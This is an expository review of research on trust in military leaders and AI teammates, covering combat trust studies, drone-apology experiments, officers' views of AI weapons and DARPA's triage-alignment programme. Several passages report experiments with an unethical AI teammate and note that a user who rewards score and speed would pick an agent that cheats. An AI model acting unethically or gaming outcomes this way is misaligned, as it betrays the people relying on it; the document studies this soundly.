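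Character can also look less important than it is when soldiers take it for granted. For *Modeling interpersonal trust in distributed command and control teams*, Evans, Cianciolo and colleagues (2010) interviewed eight people with experience in Army command groups. Several assumed that everyone in the Army had strong character, because the Army instils its values and removes people without them early on. If nearly all of a soldier's leaders are honest, honesty won't explain why he trusts one more than another, but it would still matter if one of them lied.

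A US study of platoon leaders in Iraq and in garrison linked trust to competence and character, according to the Canadian book's chapter on trust, by Megan Thompson, Barbara Adams and Wayne Niven. The study treated character as a mixture of integrity and benevolence. It matters whether caring counts as part of character or as a separate ground for trust, because a combined score can't distinguish a leader who is fair to everyone from one who protects his own soldiers at other people's expense. Another chapter warns that loyalty within a small unit can grow so strong that leadership fails. Soldiers might trust their leader a great deal even in a unit like the US company that massacred several hundred civilians at My Lai in 1968, which the chapter gives as an example of a unit with its own norms.

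### From trust to influence

In *Trust and Influence in Combat*, Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton (2009) proposed a model of how such judgments lead soldiers to follow someone. They tested it in combat and again in a non-combat setting.

In the model, a leader gains subordinates' trust in two main ways. One is to build cooperative interdependence, for instance by sharing hardship and information, so that he and his subordinates depend on each other to reach shared goals. The other is to be seen as credible, which requires both competence and good character. The more subordinates trust him, the more of his influence they accept. The organisation's structures also contribute to trust by encouraging leaders to cooperate with their groups.

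Sweeney and colleagues used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw arrows between the things they have measured, work out which correlations the arrows imply, and compare those with the correlations in the data. A modified version of their model plausibly explained the data in both studies. This makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one group of soldiers in one war.

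But a good fit doesn't show what causes what. Suppose trust correlates at 0.7 with credibility and at 0.6 with acceptance of influence. If credibility leads to trust and trust leads to influence, credibility and influence should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The reverse order implies the same 0.42. Soldiers who are used to following a leader could come to trust him, and then decide he must be credible. If trust comes first, perhaps because the soldiers like him, and affects their answers to all the other questions, the figure is also 0.42.

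Influence in the model also differs from obedience, because soldiers have to follow orders even from people they don't trust. Thompson, Adams and Niven say soldiers still show low trust by responding late, doing the minimum, giving the task low priority, or telling the leader only what he asks for. A commander who checked only whether they had carried out his orders could miss all of this.

Following a leader into danger doesn't prove trust in him either. Wong's *Why They Fight* reports interviews in which US troops fresh from combat in Iraq said they fought for each other, and also for ideals such as freedom. A soldier may therefore follow a lieutenant he doubts because he is fighting for the soldier next to him.

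### Reassessing a leader before combat

A leader can earn his soldiers' trust in peacetime without ever facing combat, where they will need that trust. In a 2010 study, Sweeney asked American soldiers back from a deployment whether they had reconsidered their trust in their leaders before going into combat.

About half the soldiers had reassessed their trust in their leaders. (Thompson, Adams and Niven, who describe the study, give the share as both "over half" and 49%.) These soldiers had thought about how their leaders behaved in exercises, mission rehearsals and the checks before a mission, and whether those leaders had the competence and character combat would demand. In 35% of the reassessments, the soldier's view of the leader's competence fell, which is about one soldier in six overall. Trust also fell when leaders lacked combat experience, handled stress badly, or seemed to lack integrity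 or concern for others. Some leaders kept the trust they had earned in training, and some gained more.

Reconsidering is a sensible way to treat a record from easier conditions. Soldiers can learn little about how a lieutenant will handle an ambush from his tidy paperwork, and somewhat more from a rehearsal of the mission. Some of the soldiers who didn't reconsider may have had good reason, such as having already watched the leader cope with hard exercises. Others may not have thought about it, and the percentages don't separate the two groups.

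The soldiers were also looking back, so someone whose lieutenant froze under fire could easily remember having doubted him all along. Surveys of returning soldiers also leave out the dead, who may have had worse leaders than the rest. American deaths were a small fraction of the force in Iraq, so this can't have changed the percentages much, but it could distort a similar study of a war that killed a larger share of the soldiers.

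### Officers who put themselves last

Caring is harder to judge than competence, because a selfish officer can behave well when doing so requires no sacrifice. In *The Impact of Company Grade Officer Self-Sacrificial Behavior on Subordinate Assessments*, Bout (2013) tested how soldiers react when an officer does make a sacrifice. Bout randomly assigned 218 members of the California Army National Guard to read one of four stories about a company-grade officer, a lieutenant or captain who leads a platoon or company. The stories differed in whether the officer made a personal sacrifice and whether the events took place in combat.

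Readers rated the officer as more charismatic when he made a sacrifice, and also when the story took place in combat. Random assignment means that the sacrifice itself raised the ratings, whereas Sweeney's surveys couldn't establish cause for any of the attributes he studied. But Bout measured charisma rather than trust, and a soldier can find an officer inspiring without trusting his navigation. The Army also teaches new officers to make sacrifices, so some readers may have given high ratings for behaviour the Army approves of.

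Bout found no significant evidence that sacrifice mattered more in combat than elsewhere. But such an interaction is hard to detect, as it was in the guard-robot studies. With 218 readers, Bout could easily have missed one smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation.

In *Why Should I Trust the New Lt?*, Meddings studied commanders' trust in their subordinates, not soldiers' trust in their leaders. A commander's position is closer to that of someone who delegates work to an agent. In 2018 and 2019 he interviewed 30 former British commanders of companies and similar units about why they had trusted some platoon commanders more than others. They gave almost 150 reasons, which he grouped into intentions, competence, communication and reputation.

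Intentions came first, and selflessness was the most important part of them. Nearly half of the commanders described selflessness as highly important, and they meant more by it than kindness to soldiers. They distrusted platoon commanders who withheld bad news to stay popular or who preferred enjoyable side duties to their main job. A quarter mentioned whether the platoon commander understood what his superiors were trying to achieve, since even a selfless officer can work hard at the wrong thing.

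Competence came second in this study but first in Sweeney's, perhaps because Sweeney's soldiers could die from a leader's mistake. The British commanders were often judging new officers in ordinary service, expected them to be inexperienced, and could correct many of their errors. The ranking is only rough, since over a third of the commanders called professional competence critical, and in a sample of 30 the gap between that and the "nearly half" for the top quality could easily be chance.

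### Trust and performance

Thompson, Adams and Niven report that Canadian soldiers with higher trust in their teams also reported better morale, more cohesion and greater readiness for combat. But the same soldiers rated both their trust and these other qualities, so a generally contented soldier would give high scores on all of them.

Trust is less strongly linked to performance. Evans and colleagues cite reviews by Dirks and Ferrin and by Colquitt, Scott and LePine that found only weak correlations between trust and broad outcomes such as performance. A correlation is usually called weak if it is between about 0.1 and 0.3, so differences in trust would account for about 1% to 9% of the differences in performance.

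Trust could still matter a great deal. Suppose trusting a good leader raises a unit's performance by ten points because nobody wastes time checking on him, and trusting a bad leader lowers it by ten because nobody stops him. If half the leaders are good and soldiers trust both kinds equally often, trust and performance won't correlate. To see the effect, a researcher has to know which leaders deserved the trust, and none of the surveys described here measured that.

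Evans and colleagues suggest measuring smaller actions, such as how often an officer double-checks a colleague's figures. These actions should reflect trust more closely than overall performance does, although time pressure and procedure also affect them.

It may also help to separate cognitive trust, a belief that the leader is capable and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with a leader who seems to care. Schaubroeck, Lam and Peng (2011), in *Cognition-Based and Affect-Based Trust as Mediators of Leader Behavior Influences*, found that both connected a leader's behaviour to the team's performance. Signs of competence worked through cognitive trust and signs of goodwill through affective trust. A leader who is short of one may therefore be unable to make up for it with more of the other.

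People can also come to trust a leader with almost no evidence. In *Trust After Just 45 Seconds?*, Olsen, Heesch and colleagues (2020) showed 280 adults, mostly students in Norway, a short video of a first responder taking charge of a car accident at night. On a 7-point scale, participants trusted a responder who was calm and gave orders 1.28 points more than one who gave orders but seemed nervous, and about a point more than one who was calm but took a more democratic approach. Olsen and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether the trust was accurate. A calm manner is probably some evidence of competence, since self-control was also on Sweeney's list, but people who are confident and incompetent can also look calm.

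### What a leader's conduct can prove

Leading from the front is weaker evidence that an officer cares about soldiers than it seems, because the Army expects it. If selfish officers do it nearly as often as selfless ones, soldiers can learn little from it about whether their own leader cares. The same is true of a robot maker's claim to put people first, if makers who don't mean it say it nearly as often as those who do.

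A lieutenant gives better evidence that he cares about his men when he tells his company commander that a plan misuses them. Arguing with a superior can damage a career, so an officer who cares mainly about his career will usually avoid it. Speaking up anyway is close to what Sweeney calls moral courage, which includes accepting personal risk to protect one's soldiers. A staff sergeant told Sweeney that he valued a leader who would stand up to the company commander so that fire-support soldiers "were used properly and not as machine gunners".

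Shared danger can protect soldiers even when it reveals nothing about an officer's motives. Suppose an officer could find a safer route by planning for an extra hour. If he will ride in the first vehicle, he will probably do the work even if he is selfish, because his own life is at risk. If he will stay at the base, the extra hour makes him no safer. Shared danger can't make him competent, though, and he may still misread the map and lead everyone, including himself, into an ambush. An officer who enjoys danger may also share risks he should never have taken. The reasoning about self-protection may not carry over to a machine, which has no life to protect.

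In the experiment described in *Immediacy, Trust, and Remote Command and Control*, active-duty soldiers carried out spoken orders faster and reported more trust when an unfamiliar leader was beside them than when he was sheltered at a remote location. But the remote leader was both safer and farther away, so distance alone, rather than his safety, could explain the results.

An officer who admits a mistake also risks his reputation to give the company time to fix it. Hardly any of Meddings's commanders distrusted a platoon commander for making mistakes, which they considered part of learning, but many distrusted one who hid them. Admitting a mistake also makes the rest of an officer's record more believable, because his commander no longer has to wonder whether he hid mistakes in the months when he reported none.

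The commanders also cared about how officers behaved when nobody was supervising them. This behavior is good evidence of whether an officer can be trusted, since he isn't performing for his superior, but it is hard to get. The commander has to hear about it from someone else. He also gives more freedom to officers he already trusts, so an officer he distrusts has few chances to change his mind.

That makes reputation valuable, and Meddings counts it among the most important factors. The commanders used the opinions of sergeants, soldiers and other units as an independent check. But several opinions, like the matching reports from the two Patriot batteries, may have a single source, such as one sergeant major's complaint that has spread through the battalion. Canadian soldiers, by contrast, rated reputation, rank and honours among the least important reasons to trust someone. They may not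 need second-hand reports about people they work beside every day.

A leader's reputation restrains him only while he expects to keep dealing with the people who know it. Of the Canadian soldiers surveyed in garrison, more than half had had changes in their team within the previous three months, and only 6% had had none in a year. An officer who is about to move on has less to lose by letting his soldiers down, and when a new officer replaces him, the soldiers have not yet seen how the new one acts.

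## Soldiers and pilots who work with machine teammates

A soldier can ask the sergeants what a new lieutenant is like, but may not find anyone who has worked with a new machine teammate. In a human-AI team, people and AI agents share a task and have roles that depend on each other. For example, a drone might scout each floor of a building while a soldier searches it.

Most experiments on such teams use games, videos or imagined scenarios, often with civilians, and researchers decide beforehand what the machine will do. These experiments can show what makes people trust a machine more, but they seldom show whether people trust it more when it is more trustworthy, which calibration requires.

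### Rank and a human face

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) found that people in a simple air-traffic game trusted a machine less when it outranked them. This may seem surprising, since armies teach soldiers to defer to rank.

In one study, 31 players recruited through Facebook guided passenger jets and supply drones past a danger zone in 24 short rounds. Every player held a two-star rank, and the agent that recommended routes had one, two or three stars. The agent looked either like a man in army green or like a machine, and the human-like versions also greeted the player aloud. Players could accept a recommendation, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

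They accepted more recommendations from one-star agents than from three-star agents, and more from human-like agents than from machine-like ones. For easy rounds, Gall and Stanton's statistical model gives acceptance rates of about 41% for the human-like one-star agent and 31% for the human-like three-star agent.

After each round, players rated how far the agent was to blame for any problems, from 1 to 7. Among the human-like agents, they blamed the three-star agent 0.62 points more than the one-star agent, and 0.92 points more in hard rounds. This matches a study Gall and Stanton cite, in which a human boss got more blame than a human employee for the same outcome. Gall and Stanton conclude that players blamed themselves more when the agent had a low rank, but players rated only the agent's blame, and they could also have blamed the difficulty of the round.

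The result for trust contradicts what Gall and Stanton predicted from research on military teams, but it fits the ratings of the Canadian soldiers who put rank among the least important reasons to trust someone. One player wrote that he started by trusting the ranking but "evolved to trust based on the situation". The players also scored fairly low on a scale of deference to authority, so they may have disliked advice from a superior.

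All six agents had the same error rates, however, so players should have trusted them equally. The stars and faces changed trust without giving players any information about reliability. Higher trust may still have been closer to the right level, since players accepted recommendations in only 21% of their 8,195 recorded decisions, and about nine in ten recommendations would have been correct if half the aircraft needed a new route. But a designer could use the same face to raise trust in a less reliable agent.

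The effect of rank is also doubtful. Players rated whether each agent seemed more like a leader or a follower, and the six averages all fell between 3.75 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, so the stars may not have made any agent seem superior. The human-like agents also had different hair and eyes, so players may have preferred one face. Gall and Stanton appear to have analysed the 8,195 decisions as if they were independent, although only 31 people made them, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

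### What an apology repairs

Every agent eventually makes mistakes, and its designers can decide what it says afterwards. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested how these messages affect trust among 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Each participant watched videos of two house searches, filmed from the searcher's point of view, with a different drone scouting ahead in each house.

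The drone's advice on the ground floor was correct. On the next floor it said the way was clear, but the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. In one of the two houses, the drone gave a percentage with its advice, such as "70% certainty". After the mistake, it also apologized to half the participants. It said a fault in a camera or its signal was to blame and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

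| Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| Just after it | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the next piece of advice | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Throughout, with percentages | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Throughout, without percentages | 3.36 | 3.35 |

Both groups lost trust sharply and then regained some of it. Both trusted the drone more when it gave percentages. The apology made a significant difference only to the civilians, whose trust recovered by 0.80 points with it and 0.34 without. Some military participants said in a debriefing that colleagues might say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but seldom "I am sorry".

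That is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish that soldiers and civilians really differ. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and one result can easily be significant and the other not, just by chance. With 35 military participants who heard the apology and 30 who didn't, an effect had to be fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The military group was also all male, while only about half the civilians were men. Because the apology combined an explanation with an expression of regret, the study can't show which part worked on the civilians.

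It is also unclear whether the apology should have restored the soldiers' trust. It mentioned a failed camera but no repair, and the drone would use the same camera to search for the next bomb. A careful listener might therefore have trusted the drone less on the next floor, and the soldiers who were unmoved by the apology may have judged it better than the others did.

The case for giving percentages is stronger. If a drone reports that it is 70% certain a floor is clear, the listener should expect such reports to be wrong three times in ten, so one mistake should not be very surprising. The civilians' trust roughly fit this reasoning. It was about the same with and without percentages before the drone's mistake, but 0.43 points higher with percentages afterwards. The military group showed no significant effect of this kind.

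This is good calibration only if the percentages are accurate, and a soldier can't tell that from three pieces of advice. The soldier would need to check about 80 pieces marked "70%" to establish the true rate to within ten points. A maker could also put "70%" on every message and get some of the same benefit. Kox and colleagues warn against treating maximum trust as the goal, and recommend apologies and percentages for cases where people trust an agent too little.

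The researchers had planned to put participants in virtual reality, but the pandemic forced them to use videos. Participants couldn't ignore the drone's advice or choose to search more carefully. The study therefore measured what they said about trust, but not whether they would have relied on the drone.

### A teammate that behaves unethically

The drone's mistake was a failure of ability, whereas *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) examined failures of integrity. Two people worked with an AI teammate on three missions in a simulated task. An accomplice of the researchers posed as the AI and took either an ethical or an unethical action in the missions. Participants rated their trust after each mission.

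Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in the AI but hardly affected trust in the human teammate. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first.

Participants gave their first ratings after the first mission, when the AI had already had a chance to misbehave, so trust could have returned to a level that was already low. The recovery doesn't necessarily mean that they forgave the AI. If the AI was still behaving unethically by the third mission, the recovery would also be a bad sign, because people would have become used to its misconduct.

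Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022) studied 40 similar teams in *Towards Ethical AI*. The AI either apologised or denied responsibility after each ethical or unethical action, but neither response restored trust after an unethical one. This result and the previous one can both be true, because trust in an unethical teammate can return to its earlier level and still be well below trust in an ethical one.

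People may have good reason to keep distrusting an agent that apologizes for an unethical act, even if an apology restores their trust after a mistake. A capable agent makes occasional errors, but an agent with good principles should almost never do something seriously unethical. Suppose half of all agents are good navigators that err on 10% of missions, and half are poor ones that err on 30%. After one error, the chance that the agent is a poor navigator rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose half of all agents are principled and act unethically on 1% of missions, and half are unprincipled and do so on 20%. After one unethical act, the chance that the agent is unprincipled rises from 50% to 95%. An apology does little to lower that chance, because any maker can program an agent to apologize.

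How much people trust an AI teammate may not depend much on which kind of misconduct it commits. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* gave participants scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that broke different ethical principles. Participants considered some violations more unethical than others, but their trust didn't depend on which principle the AI had broken. This looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution. A soldier might reasonably stop using an agent that lies in its reports but keep one that is rude to civilians, using it only for tasks that don't involve them.

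### Pilots who see themselves as parents

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so an unethical act wouldn't necessarily make them trust it less. A similar act would probably reduce their trust once they thought the machine had matured.

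People make the same allowance for human beginners. Few of the British commanders Meddings interviewed distrusted a young officer for making mistakes. In the air-traffic game, one player blamed one agent less because it was the "least experienced" and "more likely to need skill development", although it performed exactly like the others.

It makes sense to forgive a beginner who learns from mistakes. A young officer who misreads a map will probably be more careful next time, but a machine may behave the same way until its maker updates the software. A pilot who forgives the machine too early will be trusting an agent that still has the same fault. The pilot could also decide that the machine has matured after many uneventful flights, even though none of them tested its ethics.

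The pilots were partly aware of this problem. To regain trust in a mature teammate, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, and they would expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to. But they doubted they could understand its processing. A stated plan to improve is also weak evidence, because a teammate can state one whether or not it will follow through.

Engineers can test an updated agent better than they can test a lieutenant, because they can run it hundreds of times in a simulation of the situation where it failed. The pilot would learn less about situations the simulation leaves out, and he would have to trust the people who built the simulation.

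These interviews are more relevant to military use than an experiment with people from Facebook, because pilots know what they need from a wingman. But 14 people are too few to represent the Air Force, and they were largely predicting how they would feel. A pilot who calmly compares himself to the machine's parent may be much less patient after it has nearly killed someone.

### What experienced personnel ask for

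McCarthy, Asiala and others (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 of their colleagues at Sonalysts, a US company that was preparing to study how to train such teams. The respondents had backgrounds in military command and control but little or no experience with autonomous agents. Several knew only simple systems such as car navigation.

McCarthy and colleagues asked respondents an open question about what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Three wanted to understand the agent's decision logic, two mentioned a record of good performance, and two wanted it to signal when a problem was outside its limits. Two said that erratic or plainly wrong actions would damage their trust, and one said the same of surprise. These counts are too small to rank the answers.

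McCarthy and colleagues asked respondents to rate proposed features of an agent from 1 to 5. Keeping teammates informed of progress and changes received the highest average rating, 4.67. Accepting guidance from teammates averaged 4.50. Watching for conditions in which the agent is likely to fail, and warning people not to rely on it then, averaged 4.25.

The last feature would directly improve calibration because it would lower trust when trust should be lower, but it depends on the agent recognising those conditions. Patriot gave its crew no sign that the Tornado was a case its criteria handled badly. Avoiding surprise is a more doubtful aim. An agent that always does what its teammates expect will be easy to trust, but it adds little if they would have made the same decision without it.

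### Officers' trust in AI-enabled weapons

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a strong adversary and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, so the ratings can show which attributes raised or lowered trust.

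The features that raised trust fit fairly well with the standard grounds, apart from two that limit the harm if the machine fails.

| Features that raised officers' trust | What they bear on |
|---|---|
| Few misidentified targets, a large contribution to the mission | Ability |
| Protection of friendly forces | Benevolence towards the user's side |
| Few civilian casualties, compliance with international law | Integrity |
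| Human supervision, use for intelligence instead of strikes | The harm from a failure |

Officers' trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal operations autonomously. Telling them that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar systems didn't make up for a lack of oversight. The grounds for trust can also conflict. One officer, for example, would accept civilian casualties if a system saved at least as many American soldiers.

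These judgments look better calibrated than those in the air-traffic game, because they followed features that should matter. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, whereas Patriot crews had no such figure. Even an officer who knows the figure can misread it. One wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" for strike systems with no accountable human, which mixes two measures. Precision is the share of flagged targets that are real, so 95% precision means that one strike in 20 hits the wrong target. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, including harmless vehicles the system ignores. When real targets are rare, a system with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the targets it flags, for the same reason that most of Patriot's alarms could be false.

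Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in November 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that research often assumes junior personnel will trust AI, and the cadets did trust it more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The cadets may have been making a deliberate trade, since the scenario told them both what they would gain and what errors to expect. Lushenko doesn't attribute their willingness to misplaced optimism. But a cadet who accepts a high error rate in a survey might feel differently after seeing the people it affects.

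Neither group is a representative sample, and nobody in either group was relying on a weapon. Officers' stated trust may also be a poor guide to what they will use. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. Soldiers similarly follow orders from leaders they distrust. A commander therefore can't infer that a unit trusts its new drones from seeing it use them every day.

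### Robot warnings that match the surroundings

People in the field can sometimes check a machine's advice against other evidence. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022), Lin, Panganiban and colleagues had 118 participants work with a robot that checked a simulated city route for threats before a motorcade came through. At each of 24 scenes, the robot reported whether it had found a threat. Some scenes also contained visible signs of danger, such as broken windows. Participants trusted the robot more when its report matched those signs.

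This is roughly how someone should combine two sources of evidence. Suppose the robot detects 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe scenes. If 30% of run-down streets contain a threat, a warning there is right about 79% of the time. If only 2% of quiet streets contain one, a warning there is right about 16% of the time. It is therefore sensible for a participant to doubt a warning more on a quiet street, even though it comes from the same robot.

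Ignoring the second warning altogether is dangerous, because a 16% chance of an attack is a good reason to stop the motorcade and look again. The robot's sensors are most useful where people can't see anything wrong, so a person who trusts the robot only when it confirms her impression gets little help from it.

Lin and colleagues told half the participants that the robot used physical evidence, such as weapons its sensors detected, and the other half that it judged intentions from psychological evidence, such as facial expressions. Several measures of people's general attitudes predicted their trust better in the second group. An officer who wants a team's trust in a robot to be well calibrated may therefore have to train two operators differently on the same machine.

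### Trust and performance

Research cited in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* found that trust improves the performance of human teams, particularly when members depend heavily on one another. Other reviews of human teams found only weak correlations between trust and performance. Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues found no significant relationship between trust in either teammate and participants' individual performance. They note that this differs from earlier studies of human-AI teams, in which the machine failed through lack of competence.

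The type of failure may explain the difference. An incompetent teammate lowers the score directly, and people who notice can compensate by checking its work. An unethical teammate may still do its share of the task well. In *Towards Ethical AI*, teams with an unethical teammate scored about the same as the others and had shorter times. A commander who judged the teams by score and speed would have preferred the unethical machine. Similarly, a user who keeps whichever agent earns more will tend to choose one that cheats.

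Trust could also be important despite its weak link to performance. If participants could finish their own part of the mission without relying on the AI, their trust in it had little chance to affect the result. But a soldier who must walk into a room because a drone has reported it clear has to rely on the drone.

Gall and Stanton built wrong recommendations into their game, so in principle they could have counted separately how often players accepted good and bad advice, but they report only overall acceptance. The organisers of a military exercise know which targets are real, so they could measure both rates under more realistic conditions. An exercise lasting several weeks could also show whether soldiers still notice bad advice after the machine has been right a hundred times.

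## Casualty triage by machines that decide as the medic would

Some decisions about wounded people have no right answer to check a machine's advice against, as there is for targets in a military exercise. In triage, medics decide whom to treat first when they have too few staff and supplies for everyone. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, after which a small team at one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds.

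Written protocols cover much of triage. Bray (2025) lists the four tags that medics assign: immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant (people who will probably die whatever the medic does). But medics who agree about the injuries of two people with the same tag can still disagree about whom to treat first. Suppose a medic has one hour to spend either on a critically wounded soldier, raising his chance of survival from zero to 50%, or on two others, raising each one's chance from 60% to 90%. The second choice saves slightly more lives on average (0.6 against 0.5), but neither choice is a medical mistake. A medic who wants to save the most lives will choose the second, while one who thinks the person nearest death has the strongest claim will choose the first.

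### How In the Moment works

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms for decisions such as casualty triage. According to Smith and colleagues, the eventual goal is for machines to decide with the human "off the loop". Nobody would check each decision, so medics would have to judge beforehand whether to rely on the machine. The programme's premise is that they will delegate more readily to a machine that shares their priorities.

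Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe the method:

1. Researchers pick attributes on which competent medics differ, such as how much weight they give to the number of lives saved.
2. Each medic answers a series of "probes", short scenarios that force a hard choice. The researchers turn the answers into a profile.
3. Developers build algorithms that choose as people with particular profiles would.
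4. Medics see the choices of unnamed decision-makers, rate their trust in each, and say whether they would delegate to it. The researchers then test whether the ratings rise with similarity.

Cohn and colleagues record a profile as a probability distribution, because a medic who always takes a middle course and one who swings between extremes can have the same average. They compare a medic with an algorithm using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

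For the last step, DARPA (2022) planned to include decisions by a human professional and by a baseline algorithm not matched to any medic.

### A robber and a shop clerk

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario in which an ambulance worker at the scene of a shooting is loading an injured person when her partner finds a second patient, in equally serious condition, inside a shop. The ambulance has room for only one of them, and the police say that the first patient is an armed robber and the second is the clerk he shot.

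"Continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient, favours the robber, while "moral desert", the tendency to prioritise people who have behaved well, favours the clerk.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how Kitware, a US software company and one of the programme's developers, handles such a choice. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose the model rates keeping the robber at 0.9 for continuing care and 0.1 for moral desert, and taking the clerk at 0.1 and 0.9. A medic who scores 0.8 for continuing care and 0.4 for moral desert is at a distance of 0.32 from the first option and 0.86 from the second, so the algorithm keeps the robber. If the medic's scores were 0.4 and 0.8, it would take the clerk.

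With these ratings, the algorithm follows whichever attribute the medic scores higher on. If she scores 0.80 and 0.75, one or two different answers to the probes could have reversed the order, so an error in measuring her could decide who gets the ambulance. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next.

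A choice also doesn't reveal the reason for it. When Hu and colleagues told a model to value continuing care, it kept treating the robber, but it also argued from fairness, saying that medics shouldn't judge who deserves treatment. A medic who cares only about fairness might make the same choice.

### An early test of language models

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such attributes at all. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios covering six of them.

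| Attribute | What a high score means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a more predictable outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours people who acted well or didn't cause their own injury | 12 |
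| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

The researchers gave four small, openly available models a definition of one attribute at a time and told them to choose as someone high or low on it would. In another version, they asked each question five times with the "high" instruction and five times with the "low" one. To get a high-fairness choice, for example, they counted each "high" answer as a vote for the option it picked and each "low" answer as a vote against the option it picked.

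Without any instruction, the best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the labels about half the time, as guessing would. With the definition, it matched 80% of the "high" labels and 76% of the "low" ones. With the repeated questions, it matched 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B never did better than guessing overall.

These figures show that some models could understand the instructions, but not that a model can decide like a real medic, because the researchers wrote the labels themselves and designed them to be obvious. The overall score also gives each attribute equal weight, so the three protocol scenarios count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism. Three of the set-ups got a perfect score on the three scenarios for high protocol focus, but a set-up with a true error rate of over 60% could still do that by chance.

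### What medics chose

In the programme's first structured test of its premise, Cohn and colleagues had 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, judge algorithms that differed in how much they valued saving more lives or preserving patients' quality of life. Similarity between a participant's values and an algorithm's did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

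For the next study, the team shortened the scenarios and showed participants a standard severity score for each injury. Similarity now predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but not reliably for quality of life. It predicted them for both measures only after the team developed a new way to score the profiles and applied it to the same data. The new method may well be better, but rescoring data after a disappointing result gives a team more chances to find an effect by luck.

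Smith and colleagues ran a simpler pilot with 263 people who had no medical training. When a machine made the same choice as the participant in a similar scenario, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (*p* = 0.02). Their figures don't support their other conclusion, that explanations helped most when the participant agreed with the machine. Neither test of agreement and explanation in combination was close to significant, and leaving out the explanation seemed to matter less to people who agreed.

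The strongest result comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the programme's evaluation team. They recruited combat medics, nurses and other medical personnel from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and analysed data from 64 of them. The attributes included whether a medic favours casualties from their own unit and how much priority they give their own safety.

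When participants chose between an algorithm matched to them and a baseline algorithm, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the similarity score multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. The correlation between similarity and trust ratings was much weaker, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so similarity explained only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because some people give consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones, and a direct choice removes those differences.

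The 85% is unlikely to be luck. Even if each participant's several choices carried no more information than one, the true rate would probably lie between 74% and 92%. But a forced choice doesn't show that the participant would delegate to either algorithm if the casualties were real. Two Kitware researchers who helped build the algorithms also co-wrote the presentation, and 85% is the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first.

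*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), another paper from October, reports the same general finding in its title. No results have yet appeared from a British trial held at two bases in October 2025. Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the trial in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported in spring 2026 that the analysis was still under way.

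The British medics learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI, and Cohn and colleagues didn't tell their participants either. This kept general opinions about AI from affecting the answers, but the studies therefore measured whether people liked a way of making decisions, which may differ from whether they would let a machine decide for a patient. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI.

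### Shared values or shared mistakes

In the standard model of trust, the factor closest to similar values is integrity. When everyone agrees on the facts and the only question is what to care about, similar values are a good reason for a medic to delegate to a machine, because it will do what she would have done if she had been there.

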